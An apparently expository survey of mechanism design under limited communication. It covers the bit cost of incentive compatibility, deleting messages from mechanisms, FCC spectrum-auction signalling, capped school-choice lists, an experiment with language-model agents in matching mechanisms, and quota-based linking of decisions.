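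The communication complexity of a decision is the number of bits that agents must exchange in the worst case to reach it, using the best protocol, when all of them follow instructions. Suppose an hour is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 credits to agent A and anything from 0 to 5 credits to agent B, and the operator wants to give it to whichever agent values it more. A can report its value in two bits, and B can then say in one bit which of them should get the hour. No protocol can do this with fewer bits, so the communication complexity is 3.

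In *The communication cost of selfishness*, Fadel and Segal (2009) asked how many more bits are needed when agents answer in their own interest. They call this number the communication cost of selfishness, and it is greater than zero in this example.

### Why three bits are not enough

B has no reason to lie if it pays A's reported value whenever it gets the hour. The difficulty is what to charge A. If some winning reports cost A more than others, A will choose the cheapest, so the price has to be the same for all of them. In a second-price auction that price would be B's value, but B has only said who should get the hour. The operator is left with one fixed price, and no fixed price works:

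- If the price is 2.5 or less, suppose A's value is 3 and B's is 3.5. A should lose, but it can report 4, get the hour and gain at least 0.5.
- If the price is above 2.5, suppose A's value is 2 and B's is 1.5. A should win, but it would pay more than the hour is worth to it, so it reports 1 and loses on purpose.

Fadel and Segal checked that no other three-bit protocol works either. Five bits are enough if A reports its value in two bits and, at the same time, B uses three bits to report which of five ranges contains its value (below 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, or above 4). If B's value is between 2 and 3, the operator can charge A 2.5. A then wants the hour if it values it at 3 or 4, but not at 1 or 2.

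With these payments, each agent does best by being honest whatever the other's value is, as long as the other follows the protocol. This is called ex post incentive compatibility. Honesty would be a dominant strategy only if it were also best when the other agent didn't follow the protocol.

### Honesty on average

Three bits are enough for Bayesian incentive compatibility, a weaker condition that requires only that honesty is best on average, given what an agent believes about the others. The operator charges A the average of B's possible values below A's report. If B's values are evenly spread, A pays 1.5 when it reports 3 and wins. If A's value is 3, it expects to gain 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90 by reporting 3, and 0.80 by reporting either 2 or 4.

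Fadel and Segal proved that this works in general when values are independent. If some payments could make honest reporting optimal ex post under a decision rule, then honest reporting can be made optimal on average in any protocol for that rule without extra bits. The operator has to know how the values are distributed, and A has to believe in the same distribution.

Other decisions need extra bits even for honesty on average, because the protocol has to keep an agent from learning something too early. Suppose a manager agent wants one of 1,024 possible results, and only an expert agent knows which of 1,024 configurations produces each result. If the expert is honest, the manager can name the result in 10 bits and the expert can name the configuration in another 10. But the expert may privately prefer some configurations to others, and once it knows which result the manager wants, it can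 name its favourite instead of the right one. Nobody can check the result in time to base a payment on it.

The expert has no reason to lie if it must report its whole table before it hears the goal, because every configuration is then equally likely to be chosen, whatever it reports. A short exchange in which the manager goes first encourages misreporting. Reporting the whole table takes about 8,770 bits. Fadel and Segal's lower bound for this problem implies that any protocol that keeps the expert honest needs at least about 413 bits, compared with 20 for an obedient expert.

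### How large the gap can be

If payments exist that make agents honest under a given decision rule, a decision that takes c bits with obedient agents takes at most 2^c − 1 bits with self-interested ones. That is 7 bits for c = 3 and 1,023 for c = 10. The limit holds because a protocol of c bits has at most 2^c − 1 points at which an agent might have to send a bit. The agents could instead send their complete plans at the start, with one bit for each of these points. The operator could then play out the conversation itself and calculate the payments from the plans.

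The expert example shows that the Bayesian gap can really be exponential. For ex post honesty, Fadel and Segal knew only of small gaps.

In *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility*, Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2008) found a gap that grows with the number of agents. In their example, n agents have values between 0 and 1, each written in k bits. All the agents win if every value is at least 1/2, and all lose if two or more values are below 1/2. If exactly one agent's value is below 1/2, the others lose, and that agent wins only if its value is at most 1/2 below the next agent's value in a fixed circle.

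To find the winners among n agents with k-bit values, each agent first says whether its value is at least 1/2. At most one agent then has to report its full value and one other has to answer yes or no, for a total of n + k + 1 bits. When everyone wins, each agent must pay the lowest value with which it would still have won, which is the next agent's value minus 1/2. The payments therefore depend on everyone's exact value, and computing them takes at least n(k − 1) bits. With ten agents and 20-bit values, finding the winners takes 31 bits and computing the payments takes at least 190. As k grows, the ratio of the second count to the first approaches n. The proof assumes that losers pay nothing.

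Dobzinski and Ron then showed in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (2021) that the ex post gap can be exponential with only two agents. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues independently showed the same in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2021).

### A short decision with a long price

One of Rubinstein and colleagues' constructions can be described as a sale of processor time. Agent B holds 64 hours, numbered 1 to 64. Giving up hour j costs B either nothing or 2^j credits, and only B knows which. Agent A takes hours in order, starting with hour 1. It needs the first i − 1, might also want hour i, and can't use any more. Only A knows i and how much hour i is worth to it, which is slightly above or below either 0 or 2^i credits. The operator wants A to get hour i exactly when it is worth more to A than it costs B.

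The decision takes nine bits. A uses eight to name one of 64 hours and one of four values (256 possibilities), and B uses one to say yes or no.

If giving up hour 1 costs B 2 credits, hour 2 nothing and hour 3 8 credits, A must pay about 2 credits more for one hour than for none. Otherwise, A would misreport if it valued its first hour at just above or just below 2 credits. For the same reason, two hours must cost A about the same as one, and three about 8 credits more than two. The price of a given number of hours also can't depend on what else A reported, because A would then report whatever made them cheapest. These differences therefore add up, so A must pay about 10 credits more for three hours than for none, even though A and B may have discussed only hour 3.

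For all 64 hours, the difference is B's total cost, which has 2^64 possible values. An observer could work it out from two runs of the protocol, one in which A gets nothing and one in which A gets everything. The two runs must therefore carry at least 64 bits between them, so an honest protocol needs at least 32 bits, and 73 are enough if B states the price in full. Doubling the hours to 128 adds only one bit to the decision but roughly doubles the bits an honest protocol needs.

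This example depends on enormous prices, since hour 64 may cost B more than 10^19 credits. Dobzinski and Ron proved that with two agents a large gap always requires a huge number of possible prices, because each agent can state the other's price once the decision is known. If a price fits in 10 bits, honest reporting needs at most 20 extra bits.

With three agents, the gap can be exponential even if there are few prices. In another of their constructions, B and C each hold a string of k bits, and A names a position. The decision depends only on B's and C's bits at that position, but A's price depends on how many earlier positions have a 1 in both strings. The decision takes 12 bits when k = 1,024, but the number of bits needed for the price grows in proportion to k, because B and C have to compare their whole strings.

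### Guarding against senseless answers

Rubinstein and colleagues found a second exponential gap, between ex post honesty and dominant strategies. They illustrate the difference with a second-price auction in which A reports a value from 1 to 10 and B hears it before answering. Suppose B always says 1, except that it says 9 if A says 8. If A's value is 8, it loses by being honest but gets the item for 1 by saying 9. B gains nothing from this strategy, so it doesn't count against ex post honesty, but a dominant strategy must be A's best choice even when B plays this way.

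Hiding A's report from B would prevent this, but for some decisions B would then have to send exponentially more information.

All these gaps concern exact decisions, and several rely on very precise values. Rubinstein and Zhao (2021), in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions*, found an exponential Bayesian gap without either feature. A seller offers n items to a buyer that wants only one, and the buyer's values are coarse but correlated across items. If the buyer is obedient, the best selling plan takes on the order of log n bits. An honest protocol needs on the order of n bits, even if the seller accepts a fixed fraction of the best revenue.

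In the table, c is the number of bits the decision takes with obedient agents.

| Result | Kind of honesty | Bits an honest protocol needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fadel and Segal, upper bound | All three kinds | At most 2^c − 1 |
| Fadel and Segal, expert and manager | Bayesian | Exponential in c |
| Babaioff and colleagues | Ex post, losers pay nothing | Up to about n × c |
| Dobzinski and Ron | Ex post | Exponential in c |
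| Rubinstein and colleagues, sale of hours | Ex post | Exponential in c |
| Rubinstein and colleagues, second gap | Dominant strategy | Exponential in the bits for ex post honesty |
| Rubinstein and Zhao | Bayesian | Exponential in c, even with coarse values |

### What a market loses with one round

A cap on rounds can lead to worse outcomes even if every agent is honest. In a market, a second round helps because agents learn what others want, whereas in free talk it helped because a lottery deterred exaggeration.

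Suppose 100 agents each need one time slot. Each can use ten slots that are open to all the agents and one private slot that only it can use. No agent knows which of its slots the others want. If each names one of its 11 slots at random, about nine agents name their private slot. The other 91 name shared slots, where only ten can succeed, so about 19 agents get a slot, although all 100 could have had one. In a second round, the remaining 81 see that the shared slots are taken, so each names its private slot and gets it.

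In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) studied such markets with n agents and n items. If each agent names a random item it wants, the best possible number of matches can be on the order of √n times the number achieved. No one-round protocol with short messages does substantially better, and without random choices the factor is close to n. With k rounds, in each of which every agent sends on the order of log n bits, the factor falls to order n^(1/(k+1)). For a million agents, ignoring constants, the factor is 1,000 for one round, 100 for two and 10 for five, which is still an efficiency loss of 90%.

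With more rounds, the agents can come close to the best outcome through an auction in which they bid again for contested items:

1. Every item starts with a price of zero.
2. Each agent without an item names one of the items that are worth most to it after subtracting the price, choosing at random among equals.
3. Each named item goes to one of the agents that named it, even if another agent already held it, and its price rises by a small step.
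4. Agents without an item bid again.

Contested items become expensive, so agents that can use something else do. The number of rounds needed to get within a given percentage of the best outcome grows only with log n.

In *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction*, Alon, Nisan and colleagues (2015) proved that a few rounds aren't always enough. In their hardest markets, each agent's useful items sit in a block hidden among decoy blocks that many agents want, and the useful block contains a smaller version of the same problem. Each round uncovers only one layer. With r rounds of short messages, the result can fall short of the best outcome by a factor of at least order n^(1/5^(r+1)), so reaching any fixed share of the best outcome takes at least on the order of log log n rounds. They suspect the true figure is log n.

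One round is also weak when agents want bundles of items. Dobzinski and colleagues considered m items for which a bundle is never worth more than its parts separately. Unless messages are almost exponentially long, one round can leave the total value below the best possible by a factor close to m^(1/4). With k rounds and messages of manageable length, the factor is at most about k × m^(1/(k+1)), ignoring logarithmic terms. Even with unlimited rounds, protocols of manageable total length can't guarantee much more than half of the best total, according to *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (2017).

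The lower bounds also apply to self-interested agents, since they can't do better than obedient ones. The protocols may not work for them, however, because Dobzinski and colleagues left open whether agents who need incentives to report honestly can match the results of honest agents in a few rounds.

### Choosing a cap for agents with competing interests

A cap can therefore allow enough bits for a team of cooperative agents but too few for any protocol that gets rivals to report honestly. With three bits, A and B can always find the right owner of the hour if they obey instructions, but no payments make both of them honest ex post. An operator that tuned its cap on cooperative agents wouldn't notice the problem until the agents' interests diverged.

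It could then keep the cap and accept a slightly worse decision. The one-bit auction gets honest answers with two bits in total, but it doesn't always find the higher value and loses 2.8% as a result. Fadel and Segal show that such a compromise often requires only modest extra communication. If each agent's private information is a single number, and obedient agents can get within some margin of the best total using c bits, then n self-interested agents can get within the same margin using at most n(c + 1) bits.

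The overhead is also modest for most small allocation problems. For a single item, Babaioff and colleagues show that computing the payments at most triples the number of bits. The agents find the highest bidder, then repeat the protocol without that bidder to find the runner-up, which states its value.

For any rule that maximises total value, each agent can report at the end how much it values the outcome, and the operator can pay each agent the sum of the others' values. With five agents and 10-bit values, this adds 50 bits. But the operator may have to pay out large sums, and Babaioff and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings. If agents may pay but never receive money, the operator can rerun the protocol once without each agent to see how its presence affects the others. A 30-bit decision among five agents would then take at most 6 × 30 + 50 = 230 bits, provided that each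 agent could conceivably have no stake in the outcome. That is less than a fifth of what a 100-word message can carry, so the extra bits matter when communication is capped at a few bits, but hardly matter when the limit is on the length of free text.

Randomness can shorten honest protocols further. Some revenue-maximising plans sell an item with a probability p that depends on the buyer's value, and stating p exactly could take infinitely many digits. In Rubinstein and Zhao's protocol, the seller draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the buyer sends the binary digits of p until one differs from the matching digit of the seller's number. The seller sells the item if p is the larger number. Each digit has an even chance of ending the exchange, so the buyer sends two bits on average. The buyer has no reason to lie as long as it learns nothing about the seller's number except that the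 exchange is continuing.

The bounds on rounds are weak for small groups. Even for a million agents, Alon and colleagues' formula gives a factor of only about 1.7 for one round and 1.1 for two, ignoring constants. The one-round losses also come from markets designed to be difficult, where agents' wants are related in ways they can't see. Dobzinski and colleagues cite a more favourable result for the bundle auctions. If each agent's values are drawn independently from distributions that everyone knows, a single round of separate bids on each item achieves at least half of the best possible total value on average.

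## Removing messages from an existing mechanism

An operator that wants to limit communication often already has a working mechanism. The simplest change is to forbid some messages and keep the rule that turns the others into outcomes and payments. For their one-bit auction, Blumrosen and colleagues also chose new prices to suit the two messages. If the old prices stay, deleting messages can remove bad equilibria, but it can also create them or take away an agent's reason to be honest.

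### When deletion creates no new equilibria

Removing a message can create an equilibrium because an agent can no longer deviate by sending it. Suppose the agent with the higher offer wins the processor hour and pays what it offered. Agents A and B value the hour at 80 and 60, and each knows the other's value. If they can offer any whole number, both offering 0 isn't an equilibrium, because A could offer 1 and be sure of getting the hour.

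Now suppose the operator accepts only offers of 0 and 70. If both agents offer 0, a coin toss decides who gets the hour, and A expects to gain 40. A would win for certain by offering 70 instead, but would gain only 10. B would lose 10 by offering 70. Both therefore stay at 0, and B gets the hour half the time, for an expected loss of 12.5%.

*Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions* (Milgrom, 2010) gives a condition that rules this out, called the outcome closure property. Suppose that all agents except one send only messages that the operator still allows. The property holds if the remaining agent can use an allowed message to reach, at least approximately, any outcome it could have reached with a deleted one.

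Let M be agent j's original messages, M′ the ones that remain, and ω(m, x) the outcome for j when it sends m and the others send x. Outcome closure requires that, for every agent j, every m in M and every x made up of remaining messages, some m′ in M′ makes ω(m′, x) equal to ω(m, x) or as close to it as we like. The "0 or 70" rule violates outcome closure because A could originally get the hour for 1 credit when B offered 0, and neither remaining offer gives A that outcome.

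The proof that outcome closure prevents new equilibria is short:

1. Take an equilibrium of the reduced mechanism, and suppose it was not an equilibrium of the original one.
2. Some agent could then have gained in the original mechanism by switching to another message. That message must be a deleted one, since otherwise the agent could make the same switch now.
3. The other agents are all sending allowed messages. By outcome closure, the agent therefore has an allowed message with the same outcome, or one so close that it still gains.
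4. The agent can switch to that message in the reduced mechanism, so the starting point was not an equilibrium after all.

Every equilibrium of the reduced mechanism was therefore already an equilibrium of the original, so the reduced mechanism's worst equilibrium can't be worse than the original's. The only assumption about preferences is that a tiny change in the outcome makes only a tiny difference to the agent. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, point out that the argument also works when agents don't know each other's values, if we consider only ex post equilibria, in which each agent's message is best whatever the others' values are.

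In *A Note on the Tight Simplification of Mechanisms*, Perez-Richet proved the converse, that if outcome closure fails, deletion creates a new equilibrium for some preferences. His proof takes an outcome that an agent could reach only with a deleted message. It supposes that this agent cares only about getting close to that outcome, while the others are indifferent to everything. After the deletion, the agent does equally well whatever it sends, so it has no reason to switch messages. In the original mechanism, it would have switched to the deleted message. Few real agents have such preferences, so a deletion that fails outcome closure may still be harmless in practice.

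### Removing bad equilibria from advertising auctions

Milgrom applied the condition to the auctions search engines use to sell advertising positions. Suppose three advertisers compete for two positions. The top position brings ten clicks an hour and the lower one five. A click is worth 10 credits to advertiser A, 6 to B and 4 to C, and all three know these values.

In the version with more messages, each advertiser makes a separate bid for each position. The operator sells the top position in a second-price auction and then sells the lower one in the same way to the advertisers that remain. The following bids are an equilibrium:

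| Advertiser | Top position is worth | Bid for it | Lower position is worth | Bid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A gets the top position and B gets the lower one, and both pay nothing. B or C could take the top position from A only by paying 100, and C could take the lower one from B only by paying 30, so neither B nor C can gain. B and C bid zero for the positions they expect to lose, and they lose nothing by doing so. If each bid above zero carries even a small cost, bidding zero for those positions is strictly better for them, and Dütting and colleagues note that revenue is then zero in the only equilibrium.

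Search engines instead ask each advertiser for a single bid per click. The highest bidder gets the top position, the second-highest gets the lower one, and each pays the next bid below its own for every click. An advertiser can no longer bid 30 for one position and nothing for the other. If C gets no position, it must have nothing to gain by outbidding B for the lower one and paying B's bid per click. B must therefore bid at least 4 credits, which is what a click is worth to C. A pays B's bid for each of ten clicks, so it pays at least 40. If A or B were left out instead, the minimum would be higher, because a click is worth more to them than to C.

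Outcome closure holds here. When the others each send one bid, an advertiser can get any position by bidding above, between or below them, at the same price it would have paid with separate bids. Removing the separate bids therefore raises the lowest possible revenue from 0 to 40 credits and adds no equilibrium. It also preserves the equilibrium in which all three advertisers bid what a click is worth to them and the operator collects 80 credits.

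Removing the messages improved only revenue in this example, by stopping B and C from shading their losing bids to zero. A and B get the same positions either way, so no efficiency was lost, and nobody made a false statement.

The advertisers also know each other's values, and Dütting and colleagues stress that bidders use this knowledge both to coordinate on zero bids and to find the good equilibrium after the deletion. When agents know only their own values, as A and B do in most of the earlier examples, a deletion can do more harm. In auctions for bundles of items, an efficient equilibrium may then require bids on every possible bundle. Outcome closure guarantees only that a deletion adds no new equilibria, and Dütting and colleagues found deletions that satisfy it but remove every ex post equilibrium.

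The effect of removing messages also depends on the pricing rule. Dütting and colleagues proved that, for advertising positions sold under the VCG mechanism, any reduced message space that keeps the efficient VCG outcome as an equilibrium also has an equilibrium with arbitrarily lower revenue. For the search engines' own pricing rule, they found a reduced version that keeps the VCG outcome, rules out zero revenue and always collects at least half of the VCG payments for every position except the top one.

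### Coded bids in the United States spectrum auctions

In US radio spectrum auctions, bidders used parts of their messages to communicate with each other. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells many licences at once, and a licence's value to a bidder may depend on which others it wins. Milgrom (2009) notes in *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design* that a bidder reporting all its values in one auction of 1,132 licences would have to give 2^1132 numbers, one for every combination. The FCC has instead let bidders bid separately on each licence over many rounds, and in its early auctions everyone could see who had bid what.

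*Collusive Bidding* (Cramton and Schwartz, 2000) describes how bidders exploited this. In an auction that ran from 1996 to 1997, the telephone companies US West and McLeod were both bidding for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa, where it had shown no interest before and McLeod had been the unchallenged high bidder. McLeod could tell from the last three digits why it was being outbid, and it stopped bidding for Rochester. McLeod then outbid US West in Iowa, so US West paid nothing for making the threat.

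In a later paper on the same auction, Cramton and Schwartz found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used coded or retaliating bids. Those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it. They may also have differed from the other bidders in other ways, so signalling may not explain all of the price difference.

The FCC responded by reducing the number of possible messages. Bidders had to choose an amount from a list that the auction system calculated, often of nine amounts per licence, instead of typing one in. The auction with US West divided the country into 493 markets, so identifying one took about 9 bits. Three free digits at the end of a bid can carry about 10 bits, while a choice among nine amounts carries about 3.2.

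Three bids from such a list could still identify any market, since they allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. But the bidders would first have to agree on what the combinations meant, and the FCC's rules forbade such agreements. When bidders could choose the digits freely, they needed no agreement because they could use the market numbers the FCC had published. The cap therefore reduced how much information the bids could carry and also removed a code that every bidder already knew.

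Bidders could still threaten each other after the change, because they chose which licences to bid on, when to bid and how far up the list to go. If a company that is losing in Rochester suddenly bids on its rival's licences in Iowa, the rival can guess the reason without any digits. To make retaliation difficult, an operator has to hide who is bidding, as the FCC did in some later auctions.

The evidence that signalling fell is limited. Bajari and Yeo (2009), in *Auction design and tacit collusion in FCC spectrum auctions*, compared the frequency of retaliating bids and large jumps across four auctions held under different rules. They concluded that the listed amounts and hidden identities seemed to limit collusion, but described their comparison as simple, with a number of limitations. Licences, bidders and market conditions also differed between the auctions, so the comparison can't isolate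 the effect of the listed amounts.

### Why a short list makes students omit their favourite

Many cities assign children to schools by asking for a ranked list of schools, and some limit the list to a few schools. The usual procedure is deferred acceptance. Each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and a school can drop a student it has kept if someone with higher priority applies later. The assignment becomes final when there are no more rejections.

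If students can list every school, ranking them honestly is a dominant strategy. A student loses nothing by trying for their favourite first, because if it rejects them, they can still take a seat at their next choice from anyone with lower priority there.

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each, and three students want places.

| | Preferences, best first | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | X, Y, Z | Below Ben at X, above everyone at Y |
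| Ben | X, Y, Z | Above everyone at X, below everyone at Y |
| Carl | Y, Z, X | Below everyone at X, between Ana and Ben at Y |

When all three submit full and honest lists, Ana and Ben apply to X while Carl applies to Y. X keeps Ben and rejects Ana. She then applies to Y, which drops Carl to take her. Carl moves on to Z, so all three have a place.

Now suppose each list has room for one school. If everyone names their favourite, Ben gets X, Carl gets Y, and Ana gets no place, while the seat at Z stays empty. Ana does better by naming Y, where nobody can displace her. Carl then has to name Z to get a place. If both do this, the assignment is the same as with full lists, but two of the three students have left out their favourite.

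Ana and Carl have misreported if the form asks for their favourite school, but not if it asks where they want to apply. The same distinction applies in an auction, which can ask bidders for their values or their offers.

Ana's best choice also depends on what she expects from Ben. She should name Y if Ben names X, and X if he names Y, so she has no dominant strategy.

Haeringer and Klijn (2009), in *Constrained school choice*, studied limits of this kind for lists of any length. Such limits are common. They report that New York City assigned more than 90,000 students a year to about 500 school programmes and let each student list at most 12, and that about a quarter of the students listed all 12. College applicants could list eight programmes in Spain and four in Hungary. Boston allowed five schools until 2006, then adopted deferred acceptance with no limit.

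Haeringer and Klijn show that even with a cap on the number of schools students can list, students can't lose by ranking whichever schools they list in their true order of preference. The cap gives them a reason to leave schools out, but not to change the order of those they include.

They also proved that every equilibrium under a short list remains an equilibrium under any longer one. So any bad equilibrium under a short list was already possible under the full list.

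### No new equilibria, but no dominant honesty either

Outcome closure predicts this result, and short lists satisfy the property. Suppose the other students have submitted short lists, and Ana could get Y with some long list. She can also get Y by listing it alone. The assignment from her long list still leaves no student with a valid claim to a better school on their list, because shortening Ana's list gives her no new claims. Deferred acceptance gives each student the best school they could have in any such assignment. Y is the only school on Ana's list, so she gets Y.

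Outcome closure nevertheless doesn't keep honesty dominant. It requires only that, for each combination of messages from the others, some allowed message does as well as the deleted ones. That message may differ from one combination to the next, whereas a dominant strategy has to be the same message in every case. Ana's full list, "X, then Y, then Z", was right whatever Ben did. With only one place on her list, she can still get everything the full list would have got her, but only if she guesses correctly what Ben will do.

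The same thing happens in the second-price auction for the processor hour if the operator deletes every number except 0 and 100. If B sends 0, A should send 100 and get the hour free. If B sends 100, A should send 0, since sending 100 would risk paying 100 for an hour worth 80. Outcome closure holds because each answer gives A the same result as its honest 80 would have. But A could send 80 whatever B sent, and now its best answer depends on B's message. Blumrosen and colleagues avoided this problem in their one-bit auction by setting new prices so that each agent had one best answer.

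Some deletions keep honest reporting a dominant strategy without new prices. In the VCG mechanism for bundles, the operator can accept bids on only some bundles, and Dütting and colleagues note that bidding honestly on those bundles remains a dominant strategy.

The tightest cap on school lists even has better equilibria than a looser one. An assignment is stable if no student prefers a school that has an empty seat, or that has admitted someone with lower priority. With one-place lists, every equilibrium produces a stable assignment. Haeringer and Klijn give an example with two places where this is no longer true. The names here are added:

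- Dana prefers P, then R, then Q. She lists P and R.
- Eli prefers R, then P, then Q. He lists P and Q.
- Fay prefers R, then Q, then P. She lists R and P.

Each school has one seat. P and Q give priority to Fay, then Dana, then Eli, while R gives it to Dana, then Eli, then Fay. Dana gets P, Fay gets R, and Eli gets Q, his last choice, although he has priority over Fay at R.

Eli can't use that priority. If he applied to R, Fay would lose her seat there and apply to P, where she would displace Dana. Dana would then apply to R and displace Eli. Fay keeps her favourite school because she listed P, the school she likes least, instead of Q. With honest full lists, Eli would get R and Fay would get Q.

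With one-place lists, Fay could not name P second, so she couldn't keep R this way. But none of the three would then have a message that is best whatever the others do. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how well the participants can predict each other.

### What people did with three-place lists

Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2010) tested short lists with human subjects, in a paper also called *Constrained School Choice*. The 864 participants were divided into groups of 36, and each group competed for 36 seats at seven schools. Each participant saw only their own payoffs, which ranged from 1 or 2 euros for the worst school to 16 euros for the best. Participants had priority at the school in their own district, which always had room for them.

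Half of the participants could list all seven schools, and the other half could list at most three. The cap reduced the number of possible lists from about 13,700 to 260, or from about 13.7 bits to 8. Anyone who didn't get a place received only the 3-euro participation fee.

One participant, for example, would earn 16 euros for a seat at school B, 13 at A, 11 at E, and 9 at the district school, C. With a full list, the participant could rank them honestly and be sure of at least 9 euros. With three places, the honest list "B, A, E" risked earning nothing, because A and B were popular and had only three seats each. The list "B, A, C" was safe but left out E. In the sessions where the experimenters designed the payoffs to resemble real preferences, the district school was the fourth choice or lower for 42 of the 72 participants for each mechanism.

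Calsamiglia and colleagues found that more people misrepresented their preferences when lists were short, most of them by including their district school as a safe option. Short lists also led to more students ending up at their district schools.

Short lists made deferred acceptance less stable. The experimenters counted blocking pairs, which consist of a student and a school that the student prefers to their own and has a valid claim to. Deferred acceptance produced clearly more of these with short lists, though still fewer than the other two mechanisms tested. Haeringer and Klijn's results on one-place lists, which might have suggested that a tight cap would help, concern students who know each other's preferences and have reached an equilibrium. The participants in the experiment knew only their own payoffs and played once.

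The cap also affected efficiency, which the experimenters measured by average payoff, but it didn't change the mechanisms' ranking. With and without the cap, top trading cycles (a mechanism in which students in effect swap their priorities) had the highest average payoff, followed by deferred acceptance and then the Boston mechanism. In the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is final, so a student rejected by a popular school may find their next choice already full.

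Significantly fewer participants also chose a dominated strategy when lists were short. A strategy is dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Putting schools in the wrong order is an example. Calsamiglia and colleagues suggest that the risk of getting nothing made participants think harder. They also consider that choosing which schools to include may have taken up all of the participants' attention, so they kept the true order by default. Under either explanation, the cap made people less truthful but also less prone to error, and a test that counts only departures from the true ranking would not detect the drop in errors.

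The experimenters ran the short-list sessions in 2006 and the full-list sessions in 2008, at the same two universities in Barcelona. Differences between the groups could therefore have affected the comparison.

### Language-model agents in matching mechanisms

Language models follow the incentives of these mechanisms more closely than people do, at least when they can submit a full list. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had five agents apply for places with five partners, described as jobs, high schools or nursery schools. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, or on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent knew everyone's preferences and priorities, which makes profitable misreporting as easy as possible. The experimenters tested five sets of preferences and ran 100 trials for each combination of mechanism, partner description,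 preference set and model.

They counted a list as truthful if it matched the agent's assigned preferences exactly.

| Mechanism | Can misreporting pay? | Truthful lists |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship (agents choose in random order) | No | 99% to 100% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% on average |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% on average |
| Top trading cycles | No | Mostly 70% to 90% with Gemini, higher with GPT-5.2 |
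| Boston mechanism | Yes | By far the lowest of the five |

The averages for the two kinds of deferred acceptance come from the two sets of preferences in which misreporting could benefit an applicant under the adjusted version. That version cancels an applicant's claim to a place if the applicant holds it only temporarily and keeps someone else out in the meantime. In an earlier experiment with the same preferences, about 55% of human subjects were truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance and about 70% under the adjusted version. The models, by contrast, were more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance, where truthful reporting is always the best strategy.

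Top trading cycles is an exception to this pattern. Honesty is a dominant strategy there, yet Gemini misreported more often than in the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, where honesty is not dominant. These misreports can't have helped the agents that made them, so they must be errors. They also hurt the group. When the story was about jobs, fewer than half of the assignments were efficient in some settings, although honest lists would have made all of them efficient. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful in the job market than in the two school settings, although the story alone shouldn't matter.

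Misreporting often helped agents in the Boston mechanism. Those that misreported usually got a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. In the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, few misreporting agents gained and many did worse. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rules or had been too clever. The comparison is imprecise because several agents could misreport in the same trial. An agent may have done better because of another agent's false list and not its own.

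The agents in this study all ranked all five partners, so it doesn't test short lists directly. The Boston results are the closest substitute. Haeringer and Klijn note that deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism are identical when lists have only one place, because both end after a single round of applications. An operator that cut the lists to one place would therefore turn deferred acceptance, under which the models were honest about 95% of the time, into a form of the Boston mechanism, under which they misreported most and often benefited from it.

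The study also compared the mechanisms with free negotiation, in which agents wrote to each other in natural language for up to 30 rounds. When agents were paired at random each round, at most 60% of the trials in any setting ended in a stable assignment, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance. A ranking of five partners carries only about 7 bits, so the agents reached better outcomes with far less communication. But the experimenters had also replaced bargaining with a central rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the shorter messages. When agents could choose whom to write to, negotiation occasionally did as well as a mechanism, with stable assignments in up to 100% of trials in some settings.

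Some agents named the mechanism or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. Their training data probably included deferred acceptance, for which the standard advice is to report preferences honestly. That advice is correct for full lists. If an operator shortened the lists but kept the familiar description, an agent that followed the advice could list its favourites, lose all of them to applicants with higher priority, and end up without a place.

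## Quotas on repeated claims

The limits described so far apply to one decision at a time. If agents A and B compete for the processor hour every day, the operator can also limit how often each of them makes the same claim. This quota gives agents a reason to be honest even without payments.

Suppose the hour is worth 80 credits to an agent when its job is urgent and 20 credits when it isn't. Each agent's job is urgent on a random half of all days, and only that agent knows which. Each morning, each agent says "urgent" or "routine". If only one says "urgent", it gets the hour for free. Otherwise, a coin toss decides who gets it.

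Without a quota, both agents say "urgent" every day, half of their reports are false, and the hour yields 50 credits a day on average. If urgent jobs always came first, it would yield 65, because at least one job is urgent on three days out of four. The efficiency loss is 23%.

Now suppose each agent must say "urgent" on exactly 50 of the next 100 days. Whatever B says on a given day, A's chance of getting the hour is 50 percentage points higher if it says "urgent". That is worth 40 credits to A on an urgent day and 10 on a routine day. Without the quota, a false claim gained A 10 credits and lost it nothing. With the quota, a false claim uses up one that would have been worth 40 credits on an urgent day. A therefore does best to save its claims for urgent days, though it must still misreport on some days unless exactly 50 are urgent.

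### The linking mechanism

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that quotas work for a very wide class of decisions. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. The operator chooses the decision rule it would use if it knew every agent's type. The rule has to be efficient, in the sense that no other rule would give one agent more on average without giving another less.
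2. The operator links K separate decisions of the same kind and works out how often each agent should have each type.
3. Each agent reports a type for every decision, and must report each type exactly as often as expected.
4. The operator applies the rule to each decision as if the reports were true.

The rule has to be efficient because an agent can swap its reports and still meet the quota, for example by saying "urgent" on 50 routine days and "routine" on 50 urgent ones. It has no reason to swap them if saying "urgent" makes it more likely to get the hour, but it would have one if the operator gave priority to routine jobs.

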